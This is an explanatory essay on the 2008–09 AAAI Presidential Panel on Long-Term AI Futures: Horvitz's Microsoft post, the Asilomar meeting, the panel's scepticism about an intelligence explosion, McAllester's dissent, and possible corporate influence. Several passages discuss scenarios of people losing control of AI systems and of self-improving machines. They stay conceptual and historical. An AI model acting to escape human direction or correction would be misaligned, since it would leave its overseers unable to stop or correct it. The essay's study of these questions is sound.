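# Microsoft Research and the 2008–09 AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures

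## How the panel came about and what post Horvitz held at Microsoft

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 researchers who spent parts of 2008 and 2009 discussing the long-term effects of artificial intelligence on society. Eric Horvitz, a scientist at Microsoft Research, convened it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, came out in August 2009 and was sceptical of the more dramatic forecasts about AI.

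The panel was an early case of a scientific society for AI taking a view on such forecasts. Horvitz, who set it up, worked for Microsoft, one of the world's largest software companies. The company's interests may have affected the panel's questions, members, wording or conclusions, whether or not anyone intended it. The panel's scepticism may equally have been the profession's honest judgement or a way of protecting the field's reputation.

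### The ideas the panel examined

Human-level AI means a system as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. A superintelligence is a system much more capable than people in nearly every domain. Neither existed in 2009, and the debate was about whether human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, and how fast.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described what he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that does it better than people could build a better designer than itself, which could build a better one again, and so on. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describe a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. But if each round of improvement is harder than the last, the process could become very slow, and people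 would have decades to adjust.

The word singularity comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author. According to *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), Vinge meant the moment when people create smarter-than-human machines and change becomes so rapid that the human era ends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more hopeful and expected the singularity to bring longer lives and great wealth. Many writers use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably, but strictly, the explosion is a mechanism that might lead to the singularity, a period of unpredictable change.

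Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. An intelligence explosion is one way this could happen, but a system doesn't have to be very intelligent to escape control. Scientists from the panel gave the Times the example of computer worms and viruses that nobody could exterminate, and compared them to cockroaches.

### AAAI and its president

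AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society under California law and has had presidents since 1979. Its stated purpose is to promote AI research and the responsible use of AI. It runs conferences and publishes *AI Magazine*, and each regular member gets one vote.

Under AAAI's current bylaws, which may differ in places from the 2008 version, members elect a president-elect for two years, who then automatically becomes president for two years and past president for two more. In its announcement of a later president-elect, AAAI describes this arrangement as a way of keeping continuity between presidents. A nominating committee of the past president and the outgoing councillors chooses the candidates, and it may put forward just one.

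AAAI members elected Horvitz in 2005, and AAAI's announcement of the result identified him as "Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research". According to AAAI's list of past officers, he had already been a councillor, with a term ending in 2000, and he was president from 2007 to 2009, between Alan Mackworth and Martha Pollack.

The president is AAAI's principal executive officer, but ultimate authority rests with an Executive Council of officers and elected councillors. The president may set up a committee to study an issue and make recommendations, with the advice and consent of a four-person Executive Committee made up of the president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer. Under the current rules, Horvitz would have needed the agreement of a few fellow officers, but no vote of the membership or the full council. Committee members must also belong to AAAI unless the council provides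 otherwise, which favours people inside the profession.

A company scientist running an AAAI presidential study is not in itself odd or suspicious. AAAI pays its councillors and officers no salary for serving, so a president normally keeps a job elsewhere, sometimes at a company. Francesca Rossi, president from 2022 to 2025, appears on AAAI's list of officers under IBM Research, and she too led a study. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the resulting report on 17 AI topics, which AAAI published in March 2025.

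The bylaws' safeguards against conflicts of interest concern money. They cap the share of councillors who are paid by AAAI or have close relatives who are, and they bar the council's committees from approving deals in which a councillor has a material financial stake. Neither rule covers an employer's interest in the subject of a study, so Microsoft's outlook could have influenced the panel without anyone breaking a rule.

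### Horvitz's post in 2008

Horvitz had worked at Microsoft Research since 1993. In July 2008, when he gave the presidential address at AAAI's annual conference, AAAI's programme listed him as "a principal researcher and research area manager". This meant that he held a senior scientific rank and managed one area of research rather than a laboratory. Accounts of the panel often call him a managing director of Microsoft Research, but he did not hold that post yet.

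Posts collected on Microsoft Research's *Eric Horvitz* page list Jennifer Chayes as managing director of the New England lab in December 2011 and Rick Rashid as worldwide head of the division in October 2012. If the structure was much the same in 2008, Horvitz had at least two levels of management above him within Microsoft Research alone.

Horvitz's promotions came after the panel. In October 2011 Knies, in *Horvitz Joins American Academy of Arts and Sciences*, a post on Microsoft's research blog, called him a distinguished scientist and deputy managing director of the lab in Redmond, Washington. On 31 December 2012 Horvitz and Yi-Min Wang signed the Redmond lab's review of the year as its managing co-directors, and Microsoft's *A ‘Golden Era’ of Insight* (February 2013) again described him as co-director. He held each title by these dates but may have received it somewhat earlier. DeepAI's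 *Eric Horvitz*, a third-party profile, says he was deputy from 2010 to 2013, which doesn't fit the review he signed as co-director in 2012, so its dates are only moderately reliable.

Wright (2017) reported in *Eric Horvitz, Former CCC Council Member, is New Head of Research* that Horvitz had become head of research at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's biography of him, he later became Chief Scientific Officer. It is easy to see how these more senior titles came to be applied to earlier years.

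The correction weakens one version of the corporate-influence story. The head of a research division speaks for it in public and helps shape the company's strategy, whereas a research area manager is mostly responsible for a group's science. It would be strange for Microsoft to leave its position on the long-term future of AI to someone at that level, especially through a scientific society. Subtler influence is still possible, because an employee of any rank can share his employer's sense of which problems are real without being told to.

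The 2008 programme also lists roles Horvitz held outside Microsoft. He served on the Naval Research Advisory Committee and on a study group for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and had chaired the Association for Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

That last role reflects his own research, which deals with how a machine should decide when it has neither complete information nor unlimited time. Suppose a program is advising a doctor on an emergency patient. More calculation may improve the advice, but the patient is getting worse in the meantime. The program can treat calculation itself as something with a price, and estimate the net value of thinking for a further time $t$ as

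$$E[U(\text{act after } t)] - E[U(\text{act now})] - C(t)$$

where $U$ is how good the outcome is, $E$ is the expected value given what the program knows, and $C(t)$ is the cost of the delay. While some further amount of thinking has a positive net value, it pays to go on. Once none does, the program should act. Reasoning of this kind about one's own reasoning is called metareasoning. A related notion, bounded optimality, asks for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, instead of the perfect decision that no real machine could compute in time.

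Someone who has spent a career on this research will tend to think of intelligence as requiring time and computing power, and could doubt a runaway explosion for reasons unrelated to their employer. This is only conjecture, though, since the interim report does not use the research.

Horvitz's 2008 address was titled "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World". The open world is the messy environment outside the laboratory, where a system meets situations its designers never modelled. AAAI's programme entry for the address does not mention the panel. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a later set of slides (Horvitz, 2016), links the two by giving "AI in the Open World" as the theme of his whole presidency. Under that theme, the slides list technical challenges and societal influences, followed by the panel. By this account, the panel was the societal part of a programme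 that was mainly about getting AI to work outside the lab. But by then Horvitz was presenting a Stanford project he had proposed in 2014 as a continuation of the panel's work, so the slides may make the connection look neater than it was at the time.

### The study and the choice of Asilomar

The terms of reference, as AAAI published them, were broad. The panel was to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, including systems that match or surpass human intelligence in various ways. It was to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control, with the writings of Good and Vinge named as examples. Social, economic, legal and ethical questions were part of the job as well, and so was the question of whether researchers needed guidelines, or autonomous systems needed constraints on their behaviour. (Anyone looking these terms up should use AAAI's page. The copy on Horvitz's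 own site, under *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, breaks off in the middle of a word in its first sentence and has picked up a stray line about coronavirus vaccines.)

Horvitz commissioned the study in 2008. The members split into three subgroups, one on the pace of AI and concerns about control, one on potentially disruptive advances, and one on ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, most of them met at Asilomar, a conference ground on the California coast. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25.

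The New York Times dates this meeting to 25 February 2009, while AAAI gives 21–22 February. AAAI's dates are better because they come from the organisers, appear in the photo caption on both AAAI's site and Horvitz's, and fall on a weekend, when university teachers can most easily attend.

Horvitz and Selman said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for moving genetic material between organisms. Scientists had already halted certain experiments because they were worried about biological hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the work could go on. The episode became a standard example of scientists taking responsibility for their own field before anyone forced them to.

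The co-chairs borrowed the 1975 biologists' meeting's general aim of social responsibility and its model of a crisp report that both scientists and the public could read. They wrote that the symbolism stopped there. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, with fast-moving developments and a recent moratorium, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers openly found somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman did note that practical applications were spreading faster and that people outside the research community were getting hold of sophisticated methods, but they attributed the perception of urgency to non-experts. Selman drew the parallel more strongly in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, which described the panel's meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975, though he too recalled a general feeling that nothing required urgent action.

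So the panel adopted the form of the 1975 meeting without the emergency that had prompted it. Horvitz did echo that meeting when he told the Times that some AI research might take place in a high-security laboratory, much as biologists contain dangerous organisms. The interim report contains no such proposal. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told the Times that scientists should engage the public early, before opposition hardens as it had over genetically modified food. His advice concerned public trust, which a field might want to protect whether or not its research is dangerous.

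The Asilomar meeting was private, and the first public account came at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists a one-hour session on Wednesday 15 July, with Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six other members of the panel as speakers. The Times article followed on 25 July and the interim report in August. The conference listed Horvitz under Microsoft Research, the Times called him "a Microsoft researcher", and the interim report gives his Microsoft email address.

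The academic publisher Springer later reprinted the interim report in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the hardcover edition of which appeared in April 2013. The table of contents on co-editor Eric Steinhart's website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists the piece under "Skepticism". In the book, comments by Vinge and the computer scientist Itamar Arel follow it. The reprint still included a statement that the final report had not yet been issued. AAAI's page on the panel now links to the chairs' report and the Pasadena slides but not to a final report, so it seems the panel never produced one. The panel's conclusions survive mostly in a few pages signed by two of its 25 members.

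## What the panel concluded about an intelligence explosion

AAAI's interim report is only a few pages long and mostly optimistic. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panellists shared "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI and expected it to bring great benefits in healthcare, transport, education, commerce and science. The scepticism takes up two sentences in the part about the first subgroup. There, the chairs described the panel as sceptical overall of the radical views of futurists and science fiction authors, and applied this scepticism to an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

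### What the panel doubted

Someone can doubt an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity or a large-scale loss of control without doubting the other two. Machines might improve themselves over centuries, too slowly for anyone to notice a singularity. People might also lose control of a system that never improves itself, as they do with computer worms. The panel's wording is also narrow in places. Someone who doubts a "coming" singularity may still expect one in the distant future, and doubting a large-scale loss of control doesn't rule out smaller losses.

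Horvitz and Selman described an intelligence explosion as the possibility that computers will "one day begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". This is only the first step of Good's argument. An explosion also requires the improvement to repeat quickly. A computer that took ten years to design a slightly better successor would fit the chairs' description even if the successor could not design anything better, but hardly anyone would call that an explosion. So it is unclear whether the panel doubted that computers would ever design better computers, or only that the process would keep going and speed up.

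Some of the panellists wanted a better definition as well. They recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" and to separate different classes of accelerating intelligence, so that people could work out how likely and how risky each class was. Horvitz and Selman gave no examples of such classes, but a simple model shows why the differences matter. Suppose a machine's capability $I$ grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is:

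$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k I^{p}$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant and $p$ measures how much extra intelligence helps with the next improvement. If $p = 1$, capability doubles at regular intervals. If $p$ is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so people have more and more time to adjust. If $p$ is greater than 1, each doubling is faster than the last and capability reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice means it grows until it hits some physical limit. The panel expressed "overall" scepticism without distinguishing between these cases, but someone could reasonably be very sceptical of the last case and still expect one of the slower ones.

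The chairs also changed the account of where the worry came from. In the terms of reference, AAAI had cited Good and Vinge and mentioned anxieties about AI in both "the public and scientific realms". In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman presented these anxieties as concerns that lay people express and science fiction has popularised. They named Kurzweil as the voice of the utopian view and attributed the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films. They didn't mention Good or Vinge, even though the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Selman likewise wrote in later slides that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck people as too alarmist.

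### Research and reassurance

Despite its doubts, the panel shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing, ideally by mathematical proof, that its behaviour stays within stated limits. Testing a program on a thousand inputs shows how it behaves on those inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that fits its assumptions. However, a system working in the open world will meet situations that those assumptions leave out.

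The first subgroup had looked at existing work of this kind, which the chairs compared to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules for robots in his fiction. In a more detailed 2014 memo for the Stanford study he was then setting up, Horvitz wrote that much remained to be done with automated theorem proving, decision theory and program verification, and that progress would be relevant to worries about losing control of intelligent machines. So the panel supported research that would help with control while doubting that people would lose control on a large scale. These positions are compatible because the risk of a medical system behaving unpredictably is reason enough to want verification, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

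The panel also suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It wanted to educate outsiders about AI's promise and turn attention to practical, shorter-term challenges. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* later singled out this advice as an example of experts soothing the public. The advice is hard to reconcile with the panel's other recommendations, because some of the same panellists had just asked for research to define an intelligence explosion and find out how likely it was.

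This isn't quite a contradiction, because one can be confident that every version of an idea is unlikely before sorting the versions into classes. Different people may also have made the two recommendations, since Horvitz and Selman attributed the call for a definition to "some panelists" and the outreach to "the group". But Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for this confidence with the public, and the interim report doesn't give them.

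### The briefing in Pasadena

The nearest thing to a rationale comes from the July session at the IJCAI conference, which New Scientist covered in *Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?* (27 July 2009). According to the article, the panel's members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because no current project could lead to systems that improve themselves.

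(A file of highlights, probably the slides from the session, has an entry in Microsoft's publication list, Microsoft Research's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features* (2009). The title there has "Features" where it should have "Futures", so a search for the correct title may miss it.)

The chairs' interim report, which came out a few weeks later, did not discuss human-level AI at all. Someone who read only that report would learn that the panel doubted a singularity, but not that its members agreed machines could in principle match people. That agreement also rules out one possible reason for their scepticism, a belief that human minds have some property no computer could ever reproduce.

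The panel members' estimates for human-level AI ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, or from 2029 to 3009 if counted from 2009. Without the estimates in between, readers can't tell whether the panel was spread evenly across this range or whether one person said 1,000 years and everyone else said far less. Still, the members who gave the shortest and longest estimates are unlikely to have been comfortable for the same reasons.

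*How We're Predicting AI* analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, from a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. It assigned each prediction a single median date and compared them. The experts' dates were inconsistent with each other and indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. The paper also found evidence for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, a range that includes the panel's shortest estimate of 20 years. These findings are a reason to distrust that estimate, but also the longer ones, because experts who can't predict when human-level AI will arrive can't give much assurance that it is far off.

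### The argument from current projects

The argument that no current project could lead to self-improving systems is better evidence, because the members were leading researchers who could judge what existing systems did and where the work was heading. If a self-improving system would need a long programme of research that nobody had started, an explosion within a year or two of 2009 was very unlikely. Unless someone ran such a programme in secret, other researchers would probably also get some warning, because it would have to begin and show results.

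It is much weaker as an argument about the longer term. Suppose the time until an intelligence explosion is

$$T = T_1 + T_2$$

where $T_1$ is the wait until someone starts a project that could lead to one, and $T_2$ is the time that the project then takes. If there is no such project today, $T_1$ is greater than zero. That is all that follows. The absence of a project sets no upper limit on $T_1$, and has no bearing on $T_2$. To conclude that an explosion is at least fifty years away, one would need some further evidence, such as a known obstacle that researchers have good reason to think will take decades to overcome. The members may have had obstacles like this in mind, but the reported argument doesn't include any.

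The phrase "foreseeable future" makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. If researchers forecast by extrapolating from current projects, they can foresee only the period in which those projects determine what happens. It is then almost true by definition that nothing beyond the reach of current projects will happen in the foreseeable future, which could last five years or fifty.

People design AI systems, so a machine as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks could presumably design them too. The members who accepted human-level AI in principle had therefore accepted most of what the first step of Good's argument requires. To stay sceptical of an intelligence explosion, they would need to argue that the improvements would diminish or come slowly, as they do in the model above when $p$ is less than 1. They could reasonably argue, for example, that the easiest improvements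 may come first, and that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. But the state of AI projects in 2009 doesn't tell us much about whether these arguments are right.

Even leading experts can be wrong when they judge that current work won't lead to a breakthrough. Scientific American compares AI's sceptics with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This example doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes, because people remember the sceptics who were wrong and forget those who were right. Selman's later slides have an example from AI itself. The core ideas of deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from huge amounts of data, went back to the mid-1980s, but he wrote that nobody had predicted its success and that many researchers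 had moved on to other methods.

A fuller argument would have split the question into parts. If human-level AI has to come before an intelligence explosion, then for any date $t$

$$P(\text{explosion by } t) = P(\text{human-level AI by } t) \times P(\text{explosion by } t \mid \text{human-level AI by } t)$$

For the result to be small, at least one of the factors on the right has to be small. Michael Nielsen breaks the problem up in a similar way in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He argues that a reasonable person could choose almost any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for a factor of this kind, because a more extreme number would be overconfident. Two factors in that range have a product between 0.01 and 0.81. Nielsen's limits are debatable, and a panel of experts might have had good grounds for a number below 0.1. If the panel had given such a number, readers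 could have seen which factor it thought was small and examined its reasons.

### Privacy, crime and machines that seem to care

The other two subgroups were more specific. The second, led by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, looked at areas where AI was likely to cause friction with society fairly soon. One was privacy. A service has to know something about its users to adapt to them, and the subgroup wanted more research on AI methods that would protect personal information while still letting services adapt.

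The subgroup also wanted better collaboration between people and machines, with systems that complement people's abilities and can hand control back and forth smoothly. These systems should be able to explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz mentions cars, planes and surgical tools as cases where the handover matters, and gives China Airlines flight 006 as an example of the trouble that can follow when control passes between an automated system and people. Vinge, whose idea of a singularity the panel doubted, agreed about the importance of collaboration. In his comment on the reprint of AAAI's interim report, he called improving it the most important measure for a good outcome, along with continued discussion of the subject.

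The subgroup also considered criminals and hostile governments, imagining malicious software that could study a person or organisation over a long period, reason about what it had learned, and then secretly do something damaging. Horvitz adds in his memo that such software might work across several devices and services and run experiments to improve its skills before attacking. The chairs knew of no one who had done this yet, but they recommended research on security, cryptography, user modelling and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

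Members applied a different standard to an intelligence explosion. They were reassured that no current project was working towards one, yet they wanted precautions against criminal attacks even though none were known. The difference is partly justified, because criminals, computer viruses and the learning methods that they might combine already existed in 2009, whereas a self-improving system needed ideas that nobody had. Still, the panel was willing to recommend precautions against something that had never happened. It treated the two cases differently because members found an intelligence explosion less plausible, a judgement that the chairs did not explain.

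David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the third subgroup, which dealt with ethics and law. Its main subject was systems that make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or targeting a weapon. If such a system causes harm that nobody foresaw, it isn't obvious who is liable. In medicine, it could be the doctor who followed the advice, the hospital that bought the system or the company that built it. The subgroup reviewed whether existing law could handle such cases, but the chairs reported no answer.

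The subgroup also discussed machines that look or act human. A program might speak in a caring voice and appear to have moods, although it has no feelings. The subgroup wondered how this would affect its users, and recommended doing more research and involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that the Asilomar meeting had included nobody from the machine ethics community, which studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. They had a personal interest in the point, having just published a book in the field, but it is a fair one because the subgroup itself recommended involving ethicists.

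### What AAAI asked for and what it got

The names of the subgroups changed between the terms of reference and the interim report:

| AAAI's page on the study | IJCAI programme, July 2009 | AAAI interim report, August 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | Concerns, control and guidelines | Pace, Concerns, Control |
| Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | The nature and timing of disruptive advances | Shorter-Term Challenges |
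| Ethical and Legal Challenges | Ethical and legal issues | Ethical and Legal Issues |

The second subgroup changed the most. From its original name, one would expect it to say which advances might disrupt society and when they might come. It did part of this by covering privacy and criminal software, which are potentially disruptive. But the chairs gave no dates for any advance, and their account omits the 20-to-1,000-year range from Pasadena. In July, the conference programme still described the subgroup's subject as nature and timing.

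The subgroup may always have meant to concentrate on the near term. Horvitz described it in his 2014 memo as the team for near-term opportunities and concerns, with another team for more speculative long-term outcomes. If so, the original name was misleading, and the question of timing fell to the first subgroup, which had "Pace" in its title. But the interim report has no forecast from the first subgroup either. The closest thing is the chairs' remark about the field's disappointing pace.

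The word "Guidelines" was dropped from the first subgroup's name. The panel did review work on constraining autonomous systems, but the chairs neither proposed guidelines for researchers nor explained why none were necessary. A panel that thought large-scale loss of control was unlikely might well conclude that researchers didn't need new rules, but this would have been worth stating, especially as the 1975 biologists' meeting had led to guidelines. The chairs also didn't discuss jobs, although the terms of reference included socioeconomic issues.

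A final report might have filled some of these gaps, but Horvitz doesn't mention one in his 2014 memo. He wrote that many of the panel's topics "would not be easy to address in a single setting" and proposed a much longer study at Stanford for that reason. The Stanford study seems to have taken the place of a final report.

### The disagreement inside the panel

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, recorded no votes and gave no probabilities. They used words like "overall" and "some panelists", which signal that the members weren't unanimous, but they didn't name anyone who disagreed or describe an opposing view. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, did hold an opposing view.

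Shortly before the interim report came out, McAllester explained his views to Lance Fortnow, a fellow computer scientist (*The Singularity*, 2009). He wouldn't commit to a date, but said the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected two milestones. The first, which he called operational sentience, was when people would be able to converse easily with computers. They would notice this when automated help systems became actually helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself.

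McAllester thought computers would need the chain reaction before they could do everything people can. This reverses the usual order, in which human-level AI comes first and an explosion may or may not follow. On his view, anyone who expects human-level AI within a few decades should expect the chain reaction by then too. His confidence depended on the assumption that people are a kind of computer. Lance Fortnow rejected that assumption and thought the singularity would never happen.

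In the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review in November 2009, McAllester gave a 10 per cent chance of a singularity within 25 years and a 90 per cent chance within 75. The chairs didn't say what period their phrase "low likelihood" covered. McAllester could perhaps have accepted it for the next 25 years, since someone might reasonably call 10 per cent low, but his estimate for 75 years was close to the opposite.

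When someone later asked McAllester whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale, he replied that many people had supported the wording about low likelihood. He himself thought a chain reaction in the next few decades should not be dismissed, and added that he was trying as hard as he could to make it happen. His reply is good evidence that the reassurance had wide support on the panel and was not only the chairs' opinion. It also shows that the head of the subgroup responsible for the question disagreed with the answer, which nobody could have learned from the interim report.

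McAllester wasn't among the speakers in Pasadena either. The programme lists the chairs of the other two subgroups, Tambe and Waltz, but not him. He may just have had other plans that week, but New Scientist's account of what members believed came from a session without the panellist best known to have taken an early explosion seriously.

### Worried scientists in the press

The New York Times headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", is nearly the reverse of the interim report, in which the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, described scientists as comfortable and the public as anxious. The article ran on the front page on Sunday 26 July, a day after it appeared online, so far more people probably saw it than read the report. Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists and considered them reasonable, thought the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story".

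Members of the panel had raised the worries themselves when they talked to the newspaper about computer worms and high-security laboratories. But a worm can cause trouble without being smarter than people, and the headline linked these more modest concerns to the outcome that most of the panel thought unlikely. Two days later, New Scientist also ran an alarming headline, a question about the worst that could happen, but the findings it reported were close to those of the chairs.

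The interim report came out within weeks of this coverage, but its advice about reassuring the public wasn't necessarily a response to it. Horvitz and Selman didn't mention the coverage. They cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples of what was making non-experts feel a sense of urgency. The panel had also held its main meeting in February, five months before the headline, and may have settled on the advice then.

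## Three explanations of the panel's scepticism

Most of the panel's members doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming, and the group also suggested reassuring the public about it. The doubt and the suggestion may have different causes, because many scientists think an idea is far-fetched without feeling any need to say so in public.

The panel may have been sceptical because Microsoft's interests influenced it, through Horvitz or in some other way. Its members may simply have reported what they and their colleagues believed on the evidence they had. Or AAAI may have wanted to head off public alarm before it damaged AI research. More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, members might honestly have doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and publicised their doubts because they were worried about the field's reputation.

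### Corporate influence

The argument for corporate influence has five steps:

1. Microsoft sold software and expected more of it to use AI.
2. If people came to fear AI, Microsoft could lose customers or face new laws.
3. Microsoft therefore stood to gain if respected scientists told the public that the frightening outcomes were unlikely and turned its attention to practical problems.
4. Microsoft's interests had a route into the panel, because a Microsoft employee convened it and co-chaired it.
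5. Without this influence, the panel would have reached a different conclusion, or at least worded it differently.

Steps 1 to 4 give Microsoft a motive and an opportunity. Step 5 is the crux, because a company can benefit from a conclusion without having helped bring it about.

This is a general argument about technology companies and research, and nobody seems to have published it about the panel in particular. Much of the research behind it draws on the history of tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how American cigarette companies responded in 1954 to evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with health researchers, and set up a body to fund independent science. That body paid for a good deal of sound research, most of it unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The companies' motive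 stayed hidden until documents exposed by litigation revealed it in 1998. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to. They don't claim that these companies set out to manipulate academics, because no court case has exposed comparable documents from them.

The simplest way to influence research is to choose its questions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "industrial distraction". Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola funded research on obesity and lack of exercise. Asbestos does cause cancer and exercise does matter, but such research can mislead people about the harm that cigarettes or sugary drinks do. A panel under this kind of influence could honestly discuss every question on its list and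 still give the public a distorted picture because of what the list left out.

A company can also influence which people are chosen. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for cases where a company supports scientists whose views or methods already suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. In their example from heart medicine, drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe and effective. Many of these researchers became prominent in the field, and none had to change their mind or hide a result. Selection for an AI panel could be even more innocent. A chair who thought an intelligence explosion was a silly idea would tend to invite colleagues he considered sensible, and they would sincerely agree with him. However, a sceptical professor with no ties to any company might well have picked the same people.

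Funding is the best-measured mechanism. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at 267 computer science professors at four leading North American universities. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Microsoft had funded 25 professors, second to Google with 44. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the share with a financial tie rose to 84 per cent of the professors whose history they could trace.

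These figures describe careers up to about 2020, but company money was much scarcer when the panel met. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, including those of AAAI and IJCAI. Only 0.6 per cent of papers acknowledged company funding in 1998, and the share was still below 2 per cent around 2015, so it was probably below 2 per cent in 2009 too. It then jumped to 11 per cent in 2020. The method misses unacknowledged funding and isn't designed to capture salaries, which were Horvitz's own tie to Microsoft. So if Microsoft influenced the panel, it more likely did so by employing people than by paying for professors' research.

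Self-censorship is harder to detect. Young, Katell and Krafft studied corporate capture of a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and focused on what it keeps out of the research record. Employees can learn what to avoid without direct instruction. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. There is no sign that anything like this happened at Microsoft in 2009, but that doesn't count for much either way, because a scientist who quietly softened a sentence would leave no trace.

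Some mechanisms in this literature don't fit 2009. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control, and that this gives them a hold over universities like the one the US military had over science during the Cold War. But she is describing the AI of the 2010s. A professor in 2009 could do respectable AI research on fairly ordinary computers, so had much less reason to fear losing a company's goodwill.

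In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture AI regulation, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they didn't measure how much capture occurs. Such a long list makes it easy to imagine how a company could have influenced a panel, but it doesn't make it much more likely that Microsoft influenced this one.

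### What Microsoft had at stake

In 2008 Microsoft made most of its money from Windows, Office and server software, none of which depended much on AI. AI mattered more in search and online advertising, because search engines use machine learning to rank pages and choose advertisements. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google in that market, and launched Bing in June 2009. Few people would probably have given up a search engine because they had read about superintelligence. Microsoft had a stake in the long-term future of AI, but it was small and distant compared with its stake in selling software that year.

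The best account of Microsoft linking AI research to regulation comes from a few years later. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in a research group on AI ethics at MIT, described an interview with Cynthia Dwork, a Microsoft scientist and the lead author of a 2012 paper that helped found the study of fairness in algorithms. Dwork said she had long cared about discriminatory advertising. Microsoft managers encouraged her to work on it because the company was developing a new advertising system, and it would be profitable to offer one "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft declined to comment. Ochigame thought Dwork's intentions were honest.

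This is one person's recollection, but it is a plausible model of how corporate influence works on a good scientist. Dwork's managers had a commercial reason to support something she already wanted to do, and nobody told her what to conclude. But they were thinking about laws that might affect a particular product. The panel would be a similar case only if someone at Microsoft had seen a commercial reason to care about an intelligence explosion.

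Regulation could have been such a reason, but no law on advanced AI seems to have been in prospect in 2008 or 2009, at least in the United States. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter* describes how people could use doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation or protect research funding. It says this would become much more common if government regulation became a serious prospect. On that view, a company was unlikely to use doubt in this way in 2009. The critics of industry also date the pressure later. Abdalla and Abdalla say that technology companies began to lose public favour in the second half of the 2010s, and The Intercept describes a lobbying effort that has consolidated academic interest in ethical AI since 2016.

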